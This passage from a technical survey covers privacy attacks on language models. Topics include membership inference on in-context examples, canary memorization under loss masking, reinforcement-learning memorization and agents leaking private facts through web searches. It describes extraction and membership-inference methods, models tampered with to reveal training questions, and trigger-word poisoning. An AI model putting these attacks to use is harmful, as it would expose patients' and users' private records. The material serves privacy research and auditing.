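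Duan and colleagues' results do not show that fine-tuning is generally safer, because they trained only the last layer and a classification head, which limited how much the model could store. Schwarzschild and colleagues got a fine-tuned model to reproduce secret codes. The figures for prompts are also noisy, because each prompt contained only four examples to detect.

*Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added to the comparison two kinds of training that take less compute. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that the model adds to them. Soft prompt tuning also freezes the weights, but trains a few vectors placed before the user's text, where a written prompt would normally go. For privacy purposes, these matrices and vectors belong with the weights even though the original weights never change, because a clinic using either method produces them by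 gradient descent on private data and keeps them.

The attacker in this comparison saw the model's predicted label and that label's probability. On a task with 14 categories, GPT2-XL reached similar accuracy with four examples in the prompt, 300 examples for LoRA, or 800 for soft prompt tuning. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack identified 52% of the examples in the prompt, but only 1.0% of those used for LoRA and 1.1% of those used for soft prompt tuning, which is no better than guessing. Doubling the examples in the prompt to eight made the attack less successful, which is consistent with each example mattering less.

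In-context learning did not come last in every test, however. Wen and colleagues also tried copying the adapted models by training a substitute on their answers. With 1,000 queries, the substitute agreed with the original more than 80% of the time, whichever method had been used to adapt the original. When they planted examples with a hidden trigger word in the adaptation data, in-context learning resisted the manipulation well. A clinic worried about exposing patients could therefore choose a different method from a company worried about sabotage.

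### When the observer sees only text

Providers can easily hide the probabilities, and most chat products do. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, tested whether hiding them is enough to protect the texts in the context. They compared four signals visible in the output text alone: whether the model labels a candidate text correctly, whether it says it has seen the text, how closely it completes the text from the opening words, and how firmly it holds to the right label when the user repeatedly supplies a wrong one.

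With one example in the prompt, firmness identified the member in over 97% of cases on two tasks for LLaMA, a model with seven billion parameters, where guessing would give 50%. On GPT-3.5, a commercial model whose probabilities the researchers could not see, the best result on question types was above 80%. Asking the model whether it had seen the text was fairly effective on LLaMA but close to useless on GPT-3.5. Text completion was usually the more revealing signal for GPT2-XL and GPT-3.5, while firmness usually revealed more for LLaMA and its relative Vicuna. Newer versions of GPT-3.5 did not become steadily safer, as some were more resistant to false labels but more likely to complete a text from the prompt.

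These conditions favour the attacker, because the prompt stays the same between requests and half of the candidate texts are in it. The attacks also became less successful as Wen and colleagues put more examples in the prompt. The models are old, but the attacks by Fairoze and colleagues show that some newer models still leak through text alone.

### How much of an answer comes from the context

Because a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, Flemings and colleagues calculate the effect of the context directly, by running the model with and without a piece of it. For each token of the answer, they compute

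influence = |log p(token | full context) − log p(token | context without the piece)|

where both probabilities also depend on the question and the answer so far. They then add up the values for the whole answer.

If we treat Mrs Lind's code, 4071, as a single token, the model might give it a probability of 90% with her record in the context and 0.01% without it. The first probability is 9,000 times the second, so the influence is log 9,000, or about 9.1. If her code were her birth year, 1958, a model without the record might already give it 28%, and the influence would be only log(90/28), or about 1.2. This is the same comparison as in counterfactual memorization, but it takes far less compute, because removing a record from a prompt requires only one more run of the same model.

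The measure can reverse a ranking of models by how often they repeat the context. GPT-Neo and OPT are similar models with 1.3 billion parameters, but only GPT-Neo's training data included abstracts from PubMed, a medical database. When the context contained such abstracts, at least half of the answer repeated them in 54 of 1,000 cases for GPT-Neo and 47 for OPT, which makes GPT-Neo look slightly leakier. But the average influence of the context was 38.8 for GPT-Neo and 45.7 for OPT. GPT-Neo depended less on the abstracts, presumably because it had been trained on similar text.

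GPT-Neo isn't necessarily the more private model, because if its weights already contain an abstract, it can reveal the abstract whatever the context contains. Flemings and colleagues warn that low influence from the context can create a false sense of security. A clinic would need separate tests for the context and the weights.

Influence also tends to rise with the qualities that make a model useful. The version of Llama 3 8B that Meta trained to follow instructions scored 66.4 on the medical questions, compared with 37.0 for the plain version. When Flemings and colleagues halved the context's weight in calculating each token, the number of news summaries that repeated at least half their text fell from 285 to 8. But the summaries also became much worse because the model was partly ignoring the article it was supposed to summarize.

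In *Evaluating Privacy Leakage From In-Context Learning* (2025), Li, Flemings and colleagues introduced a related measure, ICLInf, for the examples in a prompt. They found that the potential leakage depends on what the model already knows, its size and the example's position in the prompt. They also used ICLInf to audit methods with differential privacy guarantees. For one family of these methods, the measured leakage came close to the guaranteed limit up to an epsilon of 10. Close agreement means that the audit misses little, but an epsilon of 10 is a weak guarantee, since it allows a single example to make an answer about 22,000 times as likely. *ContextLeak* (2025) also audits differentially private methods.

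These calculations require the model's full set of probabilities and the ability to rerun it with part of the context removed, so they are useful to an operator who wants to audit a system. An outsider who sees only a finished letter would need a method that works from the text alone.

### Why the rankings change

Real systems often choose context by searching a database for text similar to the user's request. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, studied a service that answers questions about a document and uses the most similar document in its private store as an example. An outsider who submits a copy, or even a paraphrase, of a stored document is very likely to bring the original into the context. If the service instead picked one of 18,900 documents at random, a particular one would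 hardly ever appear.

One study compared several membership tests on CNN news articles, using a Gemma model with two billion parameters. One test reads the target model's probabilities. Another uses only the final answers, and checks whether the model can answer a question when the user has supplied only part of the document. A third estimates the hidden probabilities using a second model that the attacker runs locally. When the attacker had only paraphrases, the three tests performed almost equally well overall, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.90.

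Which test worked best depended on the false-alarm rate allowed. At a rate of 1%, the tests based on probabilities and on answers each caught about 27% of the members, while the test with the second model caught 17%. At 10%, the second model's test caught the most, with 77%, followed by answers with 62% and probabilities with 56%. A blackmailer who needs to be sure about one person would therefore choose a different test from an insurer drawing up a long list of people to investigate.

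The ranking of the tests also depended on the attacker's copy of the text. With exact copies, the older tests almost always beat the two that Kulkarni and colleagues proposed, but with paraphrases the new ones often did better. Seeing more of the model's output did not always help the attacker. A model might express the correct answer "$1" as "one dollar" or "1 dollar", which divides the probability among several wordings and weakens a test that looks at only one of them. A test that compares meanings doesn't have this problem.

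The same differences lead to contradictory advice about where to put private text. Flemings and colleagues found that the early parts of one long document had the most influence on the answer, and suggest putting sensitive passages near the end. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested prompts with six separate examples just before the user's question. The last example was among the easiest to detect, and those in the middle were often the hardest. Because the prompts were structured differently, neither result is a safe rule for every prompt.

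One defence against several of these attacks is to answer from several prompts with different examples and combine the results, so that no single example has much effect. In tests by Duan and colleagues, combining 16 prompts brought the average AUROC below 0.55 on every task, but required running the model 16 times. Kulkarni and colleagues found that combining answers cut the share of members their own two attacks caught at low false-alarm rates by up to a factor of five. Neither version comes with a guarantee. A guarantee would require adding carefully chosen random noise to the combined result.

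### Whether a model knows when to keep quiet

Membership tests look for traces of private text that a model leaves in its answers even when nobody asks for that text. Discretion is a separate matter. A discreet model shares information from its context only where that is appropriate. It would include Mrs Lind's code in a message to her pharmacist but not in one to her neighbour, although the code is equally private in both cases. Such a model can still leave traces in its harmless replies, which a membership test might detect. If a model tells the neighbour the code, no statistical test is needed to see the leak.

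In her talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, the privacy researcher Niloofar Mireshghallah offered to bet that such leaks will matter more than memorized training data.

A model's discretion is surprisingly easy to damage. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models, five from OpenAI and one from Meta, on 3,000 invented conversations with an office assistant. In one version of the data, the assistant used whatever emails and files would help with the task. In a control version, it asked the user for permission first. The assistant solved the tasks equally well in both versions, and neither contained an improper disclosure, since an office assistant may normally read its employer's files.

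Goel and colleagues then tested the models on 493 unrelated scenarios, in which a model has private details about a user and must pick the appropriate course of action. Training on the more proactive assistant reduced the number of correct choices by 70% on average, which would take a model from 90% correct to 27%. GPT-4o mini had the largest reduction, at 98%. On a second test, which checks whether a model brings up information from earlier conversations where it doesn't belong, scores fell by 15% on average. The control data reduced scores by less than 1.5%, so the cause was learning to use information without asking, not fine-tuning itself.

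Ordinary datasets had a smaller but still clear effect. Two of the OpenAI models scored 20% and 24% lower on the first test after training on conversations about people's feelings, and 17% and 19% lower after training on customer-service conversations. Even training on computer code that prints its internal variables lowered scores about as much. School mathematics problems had almost no effect. The models trained on emotional or customer-service conversations did about as well as before on tests of general safety and common sense, so a developer who ran only those tests would not notice the drop.

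This is a problem for a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its letters to teach it their style and keeps the facts in the context. Warm, attentive letters resemble the conversations that made models less discreet in this study. Fine-tuning on them could make the model more likely to reveal private details from records in its context, even if the clinic removed every patient's details from the training letters.

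Goel and colleagues found no significant loss of discretion when they put up to 256 demonstrations of the proactive assistant in the context instead of training on them. They also found ways to limit the damage from training. Removing the 10% of the emotional conversations that pushed the model's internal representations furthest from privacy reduced GPT-4o mini's loss from 24% to 15%. Replacing half of the proactive office data with the cautious version helped less, since the same model still lost 65%.

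In the scenarios, a model chooses between options, and an assistant handling real emails might behave differently. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. But fine-tuning a model on friendly conversations is routine, and few developers would think to test for privacy afterwards.

### Research agents and their search queries

An agent with tools can reveal private information before it writes an answer. A clinic's agent might search the web for a drug's side effects, then its interaction with a second drug, then specialists near a small town. Each query looks harmless, but the search company sees all of them and may be able to work out who the patient is.

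Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, built 1,001 research tasks to measure what an agent's web searches reveal about private documents. Most of the tasks require the agent to find a fact in a company's private documents and use it to search for something on the web. In one example, the agent searches twice for the growth of online traffic at a firm called Lee's Market in 2020, then searches for something else that involves the figure 15%. Someone who reads all three queries can infer that the firm's traffic grew by 15%, although no single query states it.

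The observer in these tests is another language model that sees only the web queries, in order, and not the private documents, the agent's reasoning or its final answer. A search provider or a browser extension could be in this position. Gurung and colleagues count a leak if the observer correctly states, at least in part, a private fact from the documents, or answers a question about one.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 48.7% of the tasks and leaked private information in 34.0% of them. Instructing it to protect private information reduced leakage to 25.5%, mostly because it searched less. Training it only to do better research raised its success rate to 59.3% and its leakage rate to 51.8%. The trained model made nearly twice as many web queries per task, which gave the observer more evidence.

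Gurung and colleagues then added a training penalty for queries that revealed private information, either alone or combined with earlier queries. The resulting model solved 58.1% of the tasks and leaked private information in only 6.5%. It still searched the web more often than the original model, but its queries were less specific. The share that named the company fell from 43% to 17%, and the share that included a percentage fell from 17% to 5%.

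These leakage rates depend on how good the observer is. On a subset of 100 tasks, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, found leaks in 52% of cases for the original model, 76% after training for research alone and 14% after training with the privacy penalty. The usual observer had found 38%, 50% and 7%. The three models rank in the same order with either observer, but the stronger one found about twice as many leaks in the model trained with the privacy penalty. The tasks also make leaks more likely than everyday use would, because they are designed to encourage the agent to put private facts into its searches. A provider that sees only some of the queries, or sees them mixed with those of other users, would learn less.

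A filter can reduce the leaks further without relying on the model to withhold private data. When Gurung and colleagues removed every name and other identifiable entity from the queries before they were sent, the model trained with the penalty leaked in 1.1% of the tasks and solved 52.6%, more than the original model had solved without any protection.

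## Fine-tuning on answers while the private text stays in the context

With fixed weights, an operator can prevent further leaks by taking the record out of the context. That is no longer certain once the clinic fine-tunes a model on its past letters, with each patient's record as the input. The usual precaution is loss masking, in which the loss adds up −log p for the letter's tokens alone, each given the record and the letter so far. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the method because a model should learn to answer users rather than predict what they will type, and because computing the loss on prompts can make the model memorize them. (The word has other uses. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, mean by it that they replace repeated email addresses in the training text with invented ones.)

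### How masked text reaches the weights

The record still affects the weights. *EKLAV* (2026) explains that the model's internal representation of a masked token can influence its predictions at later answer tokens through attention. The error on the answer therefore sends gradients back through the masked text.

A model with a single weight *w* is enough to see the effect. Suppose the record contains a number *c*, and the model gives the correct answer the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wc)). The loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to the weight is

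−(1 − p) × c

At *w* = 0 the probability is 0.5. If the record contains a 4, the slope is −2, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.2. If it contains a 1, the same step moves the weight only to 0.05. The model was never trained to predict *c*, yet anyone who knows the starting weight and the learning rate can work out *c* from the new weight. In a real model, thousands of examples change the same billions of weights, so private values are much harder to recover, but masking alone does not guarantee that their traces disappear.

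The other factor in the slope, 1 − p, is the model's remaining error on the answer. If the model already predicts the answer almost perfectly, training hardly changes the weights, whatever the record contains.

### Why copying removes the pressure to store

Suppose Mrs Lind's letter includes the words "please quote 4071", and each digit is one token. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With this loss, gradient descent raises the logit of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token.

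If the clinic has blacked out the code in the record, the model can only guess, and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1. The loss on the code is 4 × −ln 0.1, or about 9.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the push on each correct digit is 0.9. Because nothing in the input determines the code, training can lower this loss only by linking 4071 to whatever else is there, such as Mrs Lind's name or her complaint. An attacker would later exploit this link.

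When the code is visible in the record, the model can copy it through attention. If the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.999, the loss on the code is about 0.004 nats and the push is 0.001, 900 times smaller than when the code is hidden. If these values stayed constant, 64 letters with the code visible would together push less than a tenth as hard as one letter with the code hidden.

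This argument depends on the model already being able to copy. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model with random starting weights might memorize even visible codes, because it has not yet learned to copy them. The push also measures only pressure on the output, and does not limit what the weights could contain.

### The canary experiments

The same group, who work at OpenAI, used canaries to test the effect of visibility. The code was always in the answer the model had to learn, and they varied whether the input also showed it. They fine-tuned models on four tasks. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained to rewrite rough emails and to answer questions about financial tables, GPT-OSS-20B was trained to classify bank customers' requests, and four vision-language models, which read images as well as text, were trained to find buttons and fields in screenshots.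 The canaries replaced ordinary examples, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

They measured memorization mainly by *exposure*, which depends on how highly the model ranks the true code among a set of candidates:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates. If the model ranks 4071 in 100th place, the exposure is 13.29 − 6.64, or about 6.6. Exposure rises by one point each time the rank halves, up to a maximum of 13.29 for first place. A model that has stored nothing about the code typically ranks it around 5,000th, which is an exposure of about 1.

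Exposure can detect a code before the model can write it out. After 16 appearances with the code hidden in the input, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the right code first in 199 of 216 tests but produced it in only 73. The screenshot codes were longer, for example PRJ-TQW7-2KMP, with almost nine trillion possibilities. Schwarzschild and colleagues ranked each against a sample of 19,999 others, so the maximum exposure is 14.29, and ranking first is weaker evidence of memorization than it is for the four-digit codes.

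The table gives the median exposure when the code was missing from the input at test time:

| Task and model | Code hidden during training | Code visible during training |
|---|---|---|
| Financial questions, Qwen3-14B | 13.29 after 32 appearances | 0.87 after 512 appearances |
| Bank requests, GPT-OSS-20B | 13.29 after 16 appearances | 1.18 after 64 appearances |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.29 after 4 appearances | 1.39 after 128 appearances |

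Training with hidden codes raised exposure to the maximum in every row, while training with visible codes left it close to the level of guessing, even when the codes appeared many more times. On the email task, models trained 64 times on each hidden code could reproduce all of them, while models trained on visible codes could reproduce none.

When Schwarzschild and colleagues put a different code in the input, the models trained on visible codes copied the new one. Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B did so every time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 91% of the time.

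The models also learned their tasks. Qwen3-14B answered 21.8% of the financial questions correctly before fine-tuning and between 68% and 71% afterwards, whether the codes were hidden or visible. This is good evidence that training on examples that contain a secret can improve a model at a task without making the secret recoverable by the tests used.

So partial redaction can be worse than none. If a clinic removes the codes from its records but misses them in its letters, it creates the conditions in which these models memorized most. Leaving the codes in both would be safer, and removing them from both would be safer still.

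### Codes in disguise

Some inputs fall between showing the code and hiding it, because they determine the code without stating it. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote some codes in binary, so 4071 became 00111111100111. They wrote others as a chain of fruit names. For these, they added each digit after the first to the digit before it in the code, kept only the last digit of the sum, and replaced each resulting digit with a fruit, from apple for 0 to mango for 9. This turned 4071 into "elderberry elderberry kiwi lemon".

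Exposure for the disguised codes was generally between the levels for visible and hidden codes. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, binary codes had a median exposure of 6.6 after four appearances and 12.7 after 16. Easier disguises led to less memorization. In a separate comparison where the instructions explained how to decode the fruit names, the same model's exposure was 1.7 for a simple version, in which each character had its own fruit, and 6.9 for the chained version. The model could also decode some new codes in the simple version but few or none in the chained one. This fits the idea that a model stores less when it can work out the answer from its input, although the researchers did not isolate what makes a code hard to decode.

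On the email task, the models did not learn the general rule for converting the disguised codes. After 64 appearances, two Qwen3 models gave the right answer for all 64 training codes from their disguised versions. Of 256 new codes, neither model got any right in the binary version, and they got only four and five right in the fruit version. They often got the first digit right, so they had learned part of the conversion, but they seem to have relied mainly on remembered pairs for complete codes. When the researchers put the fruit names from one email into another, both models still gave the code that matched those names.

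A model can therefore link a stored code to a cue in the input, and a test that removes the cue may miss the code. Suppose the clinic uses pseudonyms, replacing the code in each record with an internal patient number, but leaves the code in the letter. The model might learn which code belongs to which number, and anyone with a list of patient numbers could then ask for the codes. The experiments did not test this arrangement, but a patient number is an arbitrary cue much like those they used.

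### Repetition, timing and other people's records

When a code is hidden in the input, its exposure depends heavily on how often it appears. For GPT-OSS-20B, the median exposure was 3.95 after four appearances, 8.90 after eight and 13.29 after 16. But the number of appearances alone is a poor predictor of exposure, because their timing and the other training examples can also change it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B each code eight times, in the first, middle or last fifth of training. With a constant learning rate, the median exposures were 3.68, 8.74 and 13.29 respectively, as expected if later training partly overwrites earlier training. With a learning rate that falls towards zero by the end of training, a common choice, they were 8.76, 8.16 and 1.32, because the last updates are so small that they have little effect. The two training recipes also had different peak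 learning rates, so the shape of the schedule may not be the only cause. Still, a clinic can't assume that the model has forgotten the records used first.

A canary's exposure also depends on the other canaries in the training data. When every canary appeared four times in Qwen3-14B's training, the median exposure was 1.07. When other canaries in the same run appeared up to 256 times, the exposure of those that appeared four times rose to 13.29. The second arrangement contained far more canary examples, which could explain some of the increase. A more careful test on Qwen3-4B used the same examples in both conditions and changed only the position of a second group of canaries. When the second group's last appearances came shortly before the first group's instead of shortly after, exposure rose for 86% of the first group, with a median increase of 4.77.

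The cause is unknown. The extra canaries may teach the model the format of a letter that ends in a code, but in a single training run, 512 different canaries that appeared once each did not produce the increase. The increase means that the risk to Mrs Lind depends partly on how often and when other patients' letters appear in the clinic's training data. An audit that plants a few canaries in one training run may therefore be a poor guide to the risk in the next.

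### How far the result carries

Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that the low exposure of visible codes is not a general privacy guarantee. Their secrets were random codes in a fixed format, and they caution that facts about a person may behave differently. They also tried only certain prompts.

Real letters seldom copy everything word for word. A record may list "metformin 500 mg twice daily", and the letter may tell Mrs Lind to keep taking her diabetes tablets. A capable model can infer this from the record, so by the same reasoning there should be little pressure to store that detail. The model can't infer something the doctor added to the letter that isn't in the record, such as the date of a scan arranged by telephone. That date is in the same position as a hidden code, even though nobody redacted it. A clinic could look for such cases by checking its letters for private details that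 don't follow from the input.

### Secrets that never appear in the answer

Most of what is in a record never appears in the letter. If the letter doesn't mention the code, training on the answer tokens doesn't directly teach the model to produce it, and the code can affect the weights only by influencing how the model predicts other words. This would probably leave weaker traces than a hidden code in the answer.

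Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, looked for such traces in real medical data. Their largest clinical dataset had 26,306 German discharge summaries from a university hospital in Munich. They fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters to write a follow-up plan from the rest of the summary. People's names appeared in the input but not in the plans.

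To test for memorization, they gave a model the 50 tokens that came just before a name in a report and checked whether it continued with that name. An attacker could do this with an anonymized copy of the report. In an easier version, the model also received the first letter of the name. Even with this help, the results were mixed:

| Model | Correct names before fine-tuning (different names) | Correct names after fine-tuning (different names) |
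|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

The smallest model gave correct names more than three times as often after fine-tuning, but the number of different names did not increase. The two largest models in the table gave fewer correct names than before. Without the first letter, Llama 3.2 1B found one name before fine-tuning and one afterwards.

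The study also reports much larger numbers, which count any name from the dataset as a match, even if it appears in the wrong report. By this measure, Llama 3.2 1B scored 9,638 before it was trained on any reports and 11,754 after fine-tuning. The initial score is presumably high because many of the names are common. The increase is therefore a better measure than the total, though part of it may come from learning which kinds of names occur in such reports.

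Szep and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model gave the correct names higher probabilities than the original model. As with other before-and-after comparisons, some of this increase may come from the model learning where names usually appear. The number of times a name appeared in the data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more than frequency.

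These results suggest that secrets found only in the input are at less risk than codes hidden in the answer, but still at some risk. The results don't cleanly test loss masking, because a training program that computes the loss on every token would still have trained the model to predict the names in the reports, even though the plans omitted them.

### Can an attacker recover masked questions?

Some widely used programs compute the loss on every token. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* that this was the default in the version they used of TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face. A developer who assumes the inputs are masked should check the settings.

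Two groups have compared training with and without masking. Both studied attackers who tamper with a model or its training data in advance so that the finished model reveals more of the questions it was trained on. They reached different conclusions about whether masking prevents this.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-7B model that had been tampered with on 5,000 general questions and answers. They then gave it the opening word of some training questions, asked for a question that began with this word, and compared the result with the real ones. Their score is

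match ratio = 2 × length of the shared opening / (length of the real question + length of the generated one)

When the loss covered both questions and answers, the average score was 29.8%, and the best of ten attempts averaged 63.5%. Masking the questions lowered these figures to 5.2% and 14.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that masking makes extraction "infeasible".

A low score of this kind can come from ordinary phrasing. "What is the capital of Peru" and "What is the best way to learn French" are unrelated questions, but they share their first three words, which gives a ratio of 6/14, or 43%. The masked model could therefore have scored as it did without memorizing anything. But the average could also be this low if the model reproduced a handful of questions in full, and the masking test covered only one model and one dataset.

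Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, counted how many different training questions they could recover almost word for word. They fine-tuned two models on 5,040 mathematics problems, and again on a mixture of mathematics and coding problems. Then they asked for questions on about 400 topics, with an average of 100 attempts per topic. Without any tampering, they recovered the following shares of the training questions:

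| Data and model | Before fine-tuning | Loss on questions and answers | Loss on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51% | 1.84% | 1.19% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36% | 2.31% | 0.93% |
| Mathematics and coding, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34% | 1.19% | 0.61% |
| Mathematics and coding, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00% | 1.90% | 0.61% |

Masking reduced recovery in every case, but never to the original model's level. It removed between about half and 70% of the increase over that level. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, the 1.19% still recovered after masking is about 60 questions, of which the original model would have produced roughly 26 anyway.

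Tampering raised the recovery rate much less when the questions were masked. On the mathematics problems, it raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 1.84% to 6.48% without masking, but only from 1.19% to 1.70% with masking. In one of the four masked comparisons, the rate fell. Furukawa and Oprea conclude that masking reduces the leakage of questions but does not eliminate the risk.

The two sets of results may contradict each other less than their conclusions do. A recovery rate of around 1% would barely change an average match ratio. Furukawa and Oprea also made more attempts, roughly 40,000 per model, and accepted small changes in wording, whereas the match ratio stops counting at the first difference. For one model that had been tampered with, making ten times as many attempts raised the recovery rate to 19.31%.

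The type of data could also matter. Mathematics problems follow standard patterns, so a model may produce something very close to a training question without having stored it. Fine-tuning on the answers alone could make this more likely, because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers and some of the wording of its problem. The model would learn what problems in this collection look like, and some of the problems it made up would match real ones. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original cannot rule this out.

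Some of the recovered questions may still have come from the masked text. Researchers have recovered prompts even from models trained with reinforcement learning, where the prompt is never a prediction target. Comparing the model with a second one fine-tuned on other problems from the same collection would distinguish the two explanations.

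## Reinforcement learning on private prompts

In reinforcement learning, the clinic supplies only records and instructions, and the model learns from scores on its own letters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets these scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gets them from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one.

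### What the update changes

GRPO, a common method, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt *x* and gives every answer an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

For each answer *y*, the update then moves the weights in the direction

advantage × the slope of [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

and averages over the group. This closely resembles fine-tuning with loss masking, except that the model wrote *y* itself and the advantage can be negative. As *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) points out, if one ignores some refinements, the part of the GRPO loss that concerns successful answers is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on those answers. The prompt is still only something the model reads.

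Suppose the check tests whether a letter to Mrs Lind gives the right dose, and one of four letters passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The passing letter gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four letters pass, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the weights.

Many versions add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had before reinforcement learning. A coefficient sets the penalty's strength.

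Reinforcement learning is likely to store very little of a private prompt, because the prompt is never a prediction target and the reward contains little information. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit, while a random four-digit code contains 13.3 bits. Distillation, by contrast, gives the student a target at every token, although some self-distillation methods also use a reward.

But the one-bit limit applies only to information that reaches the model through the score, such as a correct answer that only the checking program has. The record affects the update through the text of the letters, and a letter can contain all four digits of the code.

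### How a prompt can still reach the weights

Models often repeat the prompt in their answers. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) looked for three-word phrases that appeared in at least half of a model's answers to a maths problem. Many of these phrases came from restatements of the problem, usually near the start of the answer. If the clinic's model restates the record before writing a good letter, training makes the restatement more likely too.

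This should have little effect while the record is visible, for the same reason that models barely memorized visible codes in fine-tuning. The advantage multiplies the push on each token, but when the model copies a digit with probability 0.999, that push is only 0.001, and even an advantage of 1.73 raises it to only 0.0017.

Claims that the model makes up are easier to store, because the prompt does not determine them. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models with GRPO for one pass on 3,609 questions from each of two sets, one about stories and one about general knowledge. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a correct answer also rewarded any false claims in the reasoning before it. The researchers turned these claims into multiple-choice questions. On average, the models chose a false claim 4.83 percentage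 points more often after training had rewarded it, compared with an increase of 0.17 points for claims about questions outside the training set.

The models learned false claims almost equally well whether or not they had retracted them later in their reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal tried a KL penalty on the story questions, but it reduced the effect by only 0.52 points. The models were choosing claims from a list, which is easier than producing them unprompted, so these figures don't show how often the models would repeat the claims in ordinary use. Still, the same thing could happen with guesses about a patient. If a model considered whether Mrs Lind's symptoms come from drinking, rejected the idea and then wrote a good letter, training would reinforce the rejected guess along with the letter.

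The scores can also depend on the documents. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) studied whether an outsider could tell that a provider had used private documents in reinforcement learning. They put a rare marker into some documents and gave better feedback to answers that responded to it with an unusual stylistic feature, such as a row of emoji. These examples made up 1% of the training data. For each of two datasets, they trained 50 small models with the documents and 50 without.

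The models trained with the documents became slightly more likely to use the flourish when the marker appeared in a new document. This difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.76 on both datasets. Chen and colleagues also tried planting random strings in the documents instead and checking whether the models assigned them higher probability after training. That test had an AUROC of 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

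The researchers estimate that only 17% to 23% of the reward model's preference reached the finished model. The figure is rough because it divides a difference in log-probabilities by a difference in rewards. If the clinic's doctors preferred gentler letters whenever a record mentioned cancer, the model might pick up some of that preference, which would reveal something about the doctors but not about any particular patient.

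### Few memorized prompts in code models

Pappu and colleagues measured memorization at each stage of RLHF. In most of their experiments, they trained Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to complete code. They had a larger model write 6,554 Python programs, mostly for cryptographic tasks, to stand in for sensitive code.

A model fine-tuned directly on these programs memorized 17.6% of the examples in the main test set. A model trained with reinforcement learning on only the prompts, using a reward model trained on the examples, memorized 0.9%. A separate set of programs contained invented file paths with people's names. The fine-tuned model reproduced these paths in 50% of its completions, and the model trained with reinforcement learning never did.

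These figures concern the code that the model was supposed to fill in, which only the reward model saw during RLHF. To test memorization of the prompts themselves, Pappu and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from prompts at least 100 tokens long and checked whether it continued with the next 50. After 70 epochs (passes through the data), it had memorized fewer than 0.5% of these prompts even with the weakest KL penalty. A stronger penalty lowered the rate. The rate was slightly higher, but still below 1%, in tests of the larger Gemini Pro that also covered ordinary language.

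A strong penalty holds the model close to its starting point, which prevents it from memorizing new private text but also preserves any it has already memorized. In another experiment, fine-tuning had taught the model to reproduce the file paths in 54.8% of its completions. Reinforcement learning on other data then left that rate unchanged with a strong penalty, but reduced it to 46.8% with a medium penalty and 12.6% with a weak one.

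A weak penalty can also ruin the model. In one run, the model learned to answer every request with "#", which starts a comment in Python. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores, because 40% to 50% of the lines in the programs were comments.

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences between answers. Pappu and colleagues tested one such method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), on two- and seven-billion-parameter Gemma models. The models memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the main examples, about as many as under direct fine-tuning, though both memorized only 0.6% of the examples with file paths. The comparison isn't exact because the base models differ, but the high rates make sense, since IPO raises the probability of the preferred text itself. If the clinic's doctors rate letters that contain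 patients' details, training a reward model on the ratings is probably safer than training the letter-writing model on them directly, but the reward model would then need its own protection.

### Prompts repeated word for word

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that a model can repeat prompts from its reinforcement learning data exactly. They studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters whose developers published its reinforcement learning training data. Chat models use a fixed template around each message. The researchers gave the model only the opening of its template, so that it had to write the user's question itself, and repeated this 100,000 times. The model consistently wrote a question, some reasoning and an answer. Some of the questions matched the training data word for word, including one about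 the quotient of two particular polynomials.

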